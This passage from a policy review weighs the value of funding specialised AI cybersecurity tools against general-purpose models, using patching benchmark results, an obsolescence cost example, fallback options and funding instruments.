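A purpose-built system may be obsolete before it has paid for itself if a general-purpose model will soon do the same job. Recent tests of software patching mostly support this argument. *Vul4Py* (2026) compared several approaches on 100 flaws in Python programs. Three general software agents correctly fixed 41, 29 and 22 of them, while APPATCH, a tool designed for patching, fixed two. On 19 Java flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* found that Claude Code fixed 16 and the best specialised agent fixed 13, although Claude Code used far more tokens.

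*ATLANTIS* describes how Team Atlanta, which won AIxCC, modelled one of its patching agents on Claude Code, a general-purpose product that Anthropic released while the team was preparing for the contest.

Training a model for the task may add little accuracy. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) tested two related open models in a system that detects vulnerabilities by looking up descriptions of past ones. The model specialised in code was about one percentage point more accurate than the general-purpose one.

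The best evidence on the other side comes from *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that repairs flaws without being given a proof of vulnerability. Such proofs are usually unavailable. *ExploreRepair* cites a finding that only 4.1% of 75,807 published vulnerabilities had a public one within a year. One agent traces how the code fits together, another works out what the developers intended, and a third tries to write its own proof. Further agents then combine their findings into one patch.

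The specialised system succeeded on 39.6% of 169 flaws with GPT-5.6-Luna, while Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, succeeded on 34.3% with the same model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the rates were 71.6% and 43.8%. So a good specialised harness can still beat a general one. But changing the model raised the specialised system's success rate by 32 points, more than the harness added with either model. EvoRepair, another specialised system, succeeded on only 23.6% with GPT-5.6-Luna, although the researchers had removed information it normally relies on.

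The internet security company Cloudflare also argues for a specialised harness. It says a general coding agent considers one hypothesis at a time and runs out of working memory after reading a small part of a large codebase. Cloudflare recommends using one model to find flaws and a different one to check them. Its harness works with any model, so a better model makes the harness more useful instead of replacing it.

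### The obsolescence sum

Suppose a government spends £18 million, the size of ARIA's cancelled award, on a system that takes two years to build. Once finished, the system prevents £12 million of damage a year that general-purpose models would not have prevented, until those models match it. The £12 million is invented, because nobody has measured the real figure.

| General-purpose models match the system at the end of | Total benefit | Benefit minus cost |
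|---|---|---|
| Year two | Nothing | −£18 million |
| Year three | £12 million | −£6 million |
| Year four | £24 million | +£6 million |
| Year five | £36 million | +£18 million |

The system needs 18 months of use to cover its cost, so it breaks even if general-purpose models take three and a half years to catch up. If they are equally likely to catch up at year three or year four, the government can expect only to get its money back.

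Small changes in the assumptions matter a lot. General-purpose models usually improve gradually, so the system's advantage might shrink steadily from the day it is finished. If the benefit fell evenly from £12 million a year to nothing by the end of year four, it would total £12 million instead of £24 million, and the project would lose money.

Delay reduces a project's value just as much. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* invited people to develop a new organisation to receive the single £18 million grant. If setting up the organisation added six months, a match at the end of year four would leave only 18 months of use, and the project would just break even.

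The sum also shows why a funder should decide early. If the government has spent £9 million after a year and then learns that general-purpose models will catch up at the end of year three, finishing the system will cost another £9 million and still bring £12 million of benefit. The government should then finish the project, even though the total cost of £18 million exceeds the benefit and it should not have started. ARIA cancelled its competition before awarding the main grant, when stopping saved the most.

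Axios reports that US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, is using its first dedicated AI funding to try commercial models and to build infrastructure that lets operators switch between them. Being able to switch makes the choice of any one model less risky.

### What keeps its value longer

A project can also pay for itself through work that outlasts its model. In the example, suppose data and tests provide £4 million of the yearly benefit. If general-purpose models match everything else at the end of year three, the project is £6 million short, but another 18 months of use from the data and tests would make up the difference.

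Data stays useful because a model cannot deduce a measurement nobody has made or a secret nobody has shared with it. GUIDE's protein measurements and the NNSA's list of warning signs should therefore stay useful longer than the software built on them.

Tests can remain useful after the systems they were first used on have been replaced. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by members of Team Atlanta, which won the AIxCC final, tests ten combinations of general coding agents and newer frontier models on 63 crashes from that final. But published tests lose value if developers train models on the answers. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using a model whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final. Researchers testing today's models can't rely on such an early cutoff, so a funder should pay for a steady supply of new tests and keep some of them secret.

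Proof tools become more useful as models improve, because a model that writes more proofs gives people more reason to use a proof checker. Conventional software tools may also remain useful. Team Atlanta concluded from AIxCC that "AI alone isn’t enough", and that it had to adapt older program-analysis tools extensively before they worked on large projects. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but still see a use for conventional tools because models make things up and give inconsistent answers.

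The capacity to repair software becomes more valuable as flaws become easier to find, because each maintainer receives more reports. It would lose value if models could write patches that nobody needed to check. Models were still far from doing so in *SecProbe* (2026), which gave coding agents 353 tasks in repositories with security flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol came second and fully solved only 25% of them, though OpenAI's later models may do better.

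### What companies would have built anyway

Companies now build many defensive tools without public money. Anthropic, AISLE and Cloudflare all search code for vulnerabilities, so a government that launched a contest like AIxCC today would probably gain less from its prizes. The case for such a contest was stronger in August 2023, when DARPA announced AIxCC. AISLE's record, for example, goes back only to mid-2025.

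Public money can still be worthwhile if it gets a tool to defenders sooner. If a company would have released an equivalent tool a year after the government's, the funding buys one year of protection. In the example above, that year is worth £12 million but cost £18 million. Additionality therefore depends on the same calculation as obsolescence, with a private competitor's tool in place of a general-purpose model.

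The case for public money varies widely across the programmes in the table. It is strongest for the NNSA's list and weaker for some of AI Forge's research. Releasing the work as open source adds something a company might not have offered, but only if people use it.

A funder could check whether its grants pay for work that would not otherwise happen by following the applicants it narrowly rejected. AISI, for example, turned down more than 700 applications to the Alignment Project. Its grants probably made little difference if most of the best rejected projects went ahead with other money, and were necessary if most of them stopped. Checking would cost little more than a survey a year later, and would give better evidence than an applicant's promise that the work depends on the grant.

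### Helping attackers

Attackers can download the AIxCC bug finders too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt these systems to write exploits, or use their study to build better attack tools, but they reply that the systems also repair the flaws they find. The organisers of the final keep the details of new flaws private until there is a fix or, typically, 90 days have passed.

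The reply is only partly convincing. An attacker can use an open-source system to find flaws and ignore its patching half, while a defender needs both halves and must then install the patch. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term for similar reasons. AI can speed up finding and exploiting a flaw, but defenders still have to check alerts, coordinate teams and avoid breaking working systems. In a survey of 111 national security experts reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57% agreed that AI was helping attackers more than defenders for now.

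Tools that find flaws can also help attackers, but many other specialised systems do not have this problem. griDNA cannot break into a power grid, although an attacker with a copy could practise evading it. A proof that a program is secure gives an attacker very little help. A general-purpose model that could replace all these tools would also be capable of attacks, so a narrow system can be safer to publish.

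Withholding a specialised bug finder achieves little once attackers can download an equally good general-purpose model. Until then, a funder could require its teams to run a new bug finder on widely used software for a few months, and help maintainers fix the bugs it finds, before releasing it.

### Narrow systems and predictable fallbacks

A system that does one job is easier to test, because engineers can list most of the conditions it will meet. They can also limit what it is able to do. The National Academies warn that generative AI offers no clear guarantees about its behaviour and that even experts cannot always predict it.

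*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, sets out 16 policy options, including a "deterministic" fallback for critical security functions. A deterministic system follows strict rules and has predictable outputs, whereas a generative model may give different answers to the same question. The fallback could be a rule-based tool or a manual procedure, and an organisation would switch to it if its AI failed, became unavailable or behaved in unintended ways.

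For example, a hospital might use an AI agent to read security alerts and disconnect infected computers. If the agent starts disconnecting uninfected ones, staff can turn it off and switch to a fixed rule that disconnects only computers that contact an address on a list of known threats. The rule will miss new attacks, but staff know exactly what it will do. Dalrymple's plan for the power grid included a similar safeguard, a backup controller.

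GAO's other options include requiring human approval for important actions, keeping unpredictable AI out of consequential functions until it has been certified, and maintaining staff's existing security skills. A manual fallback depends on those skills, and staff who have left the work to an AI for two years may have lost them.

Narrow systems are not always reliable. A deepfake detector can be consistently wrong about videos from a new generator, and griDNA's designers cannot list in advance everything that will trigger an alert. Reliability is a good reason to fund a specialised system only when independent tests show that it works in the conditions it will face. Simple rule-based fallbacks need little new research, so public money would be better spent on rehearsing the switch to them than on researching them.

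### Tools that operators do not use

Infrastructure operators have been slow to adopt the AIxCC systems, and the experts in the survey saw the same problem more generally. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, concluded that "the bottleneck is deploying cyber defense at scale, not the technology itself". *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise argues that AI will not help defenders automatically.

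Official approval can be a large part of the delay. *Outpaced*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the US government's process for authorising systems as a major barrier to getting secure technology to the armed forces quickly. A year spent waiting for approval counts as much towards obsolescence as a year of extra development.

General-purpose tools face many of the same obstacles, so slow adoption is a weak reason to choose them over specialised ones. It is a much better reason to spend less on building tools and more on installing them. Specialised tools can even have an advantage. Infrastructure operators often have customised equipment on which patches are hard to test, and the AIxCC systems had to check their own patches. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that a lot of time in conversations with these operators is spent on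 this self-checking.

Cost may also favour specialised tools. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said that a company using Claude to look for flaws might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on tokens "and not even realize it". He is not a neutral source, because his firm maintains a cheaper alternative, but a small utility could not risk a bill of that size.

Talking to users early costs relatively little. SAILS, a team in ARIA's programme, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains as it identified the most promising uses for its methods. A funder could also hold back part of a project's money until an operator has used the result for six months. That would give researchers a reason to deal with approvals and training.

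### Comparing value without an agreed measure

GAO and the National Academies both found no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at cyberattack or cyber defence. This makes the programmes' value for money very hard to compare. A funder would need to divide the protection each programme provides by its cost, but four of the ten programmes in the table have no public total cost, and there is no common unit of protection. DARPA counts flaws and patches, while NIST proposes to judge CAISI by its number of reports.

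Even two tools for the same job can be hard to rank. *SecProbe* ran its tasks with two general harnesses, Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent. With several models, Terminus-2 fully solved more tasks, but mini-SWE-agent had the higher average score across the models tested. A funder could justify buying either, depending on whether it values partial repairs.

*PROBE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could find bugs that maintainers had already fixed. The best run found fewer than 21% of them, and at most 8.1% of an agent's reports matched one. The other reports might be false alarms or real bugs that nobody has fixed, so the agents' accuracy could be much higher than 8.1%.

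The cost figures in *PROBE* are also open to interpretation. As spending rose from $8 to $131, the share of known bugs found rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The cheapest run cost about $1.50 per percentage point, and each further point cost about $10. The value of the extra spending depends on how serious the bugs are, which the percentages don't measure.

GAO lists three options for filling gaps in research:

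- Expanding research that would help people adopt AI safely for cybersecurity
- Developing ways to manage the identities of AI agents, so that a network can tell which agent is acting and what it may do
- Expanding environments for testing AI

GAO presents these as options to choose from, but testing environments should come first, because without them a funder cannot tell whether the other research has worked. Another of GAO's options, judging AI security products by the value they add, would be very difficult without better tests. *Federal Government Should Partner with Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, proposes that agencies and AI companies run such environments together and use realistic attacks. The companies' knowledge would help, but the government should choose the final tests itself. Experts in the survey warned that the government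 currently has to take companies' claims "on faith rather than measurement".

Better records would help in judging costs. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later purchases. The agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024.

A funder can start comparing systems before criteria are agreed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the organisers of future contests enter simple systems as a baseline. Any programme could do the same by running the best available general-purpose model, with a basic harness, on the same secret test as the system it is funding. If it also counted the hours people spent checking the results, it could see how much protection the specialised work had added and what it had cost.

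### Matching the instrument to the problem

| Problem | Most suitable instrument | Evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal, automatic scoring, many possible methods | Prize with some money up front | Moderate |
| Several years of research with regular tests | Competing contracts with an independent evaluator | Moderate for the research, weak for adoption |
| Fast-moving technical problem | Short awards that the funder can stop | Weak, as results are still to come |
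| Secret data, or testing that never ends | Core budget | Fairly strong for testing, mixed for laboratories |
| Important question with no good test yet | Grant | Weak, as most projects are recent |
| A task general-purpose models already do well | Buying access and expert help | Weak, resting largely on one incident |
| Repairing shared software | Long-term funding for maintainers | Strong for the need, weak for the remedy |

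Prizes worked reasonably well for AIxCC because a computer could check whether an input crashed a program. But this was one contest, and DARPA paid most of the prize money before the final, so it is limited evidence for prizes awarded only for success.

Competing contracts let DARPA compare several approaches to media forensics, and NIST's yearly tests made the comparison fair. The programmes provide much less evidence that competing contracts get tools into use. Shorter commitments make more sense where the technology changes every few months. ARIA now reviews cybersecurity proposals in quarterly batches and may make no awards in a given quarter. The obsolescence calculation supports this approach, but neither ARIA's new projects nor AI Forge's have published results that could confirm it.

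The evidence for core budgets is strongest for testing work. AI companies' own safety reports list flaws that AISI found, which is strong evidence that its tests are useful. The laboratories' record is harder to judge because of secrecy and missing cost figures. CAISI's experience also shows that a core budget cannot protect an institute from political interference.

Grants suit alignment research because nobody yet knows how to test whether people can supervise an AI more capable than themselves. An agency that wrote a contract with fixed targets would probably choose the wrong ones. For tasks that general-purpose models already do, such as reading attack logs, buying access and expert help should be quicker than building a new system. The main evidence for this is Hugging Face's experience, but that company had far more expertise than most defenders.

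Repair has the widest gap between need and funding. At a House hearing summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, one witness proposed a large, federally supported non-profit to maintain critical open-source software and fix its security problems. Anthropic's backlog of unpatched flaws is strong evidence that maintainers need help, but the evidence that money would clear such a backlog is weaker. AIxCC's bonus round paid for work on real flaws, but the money went to the teams that found them, so it provides little evidence of what maintainers could do with more funding.
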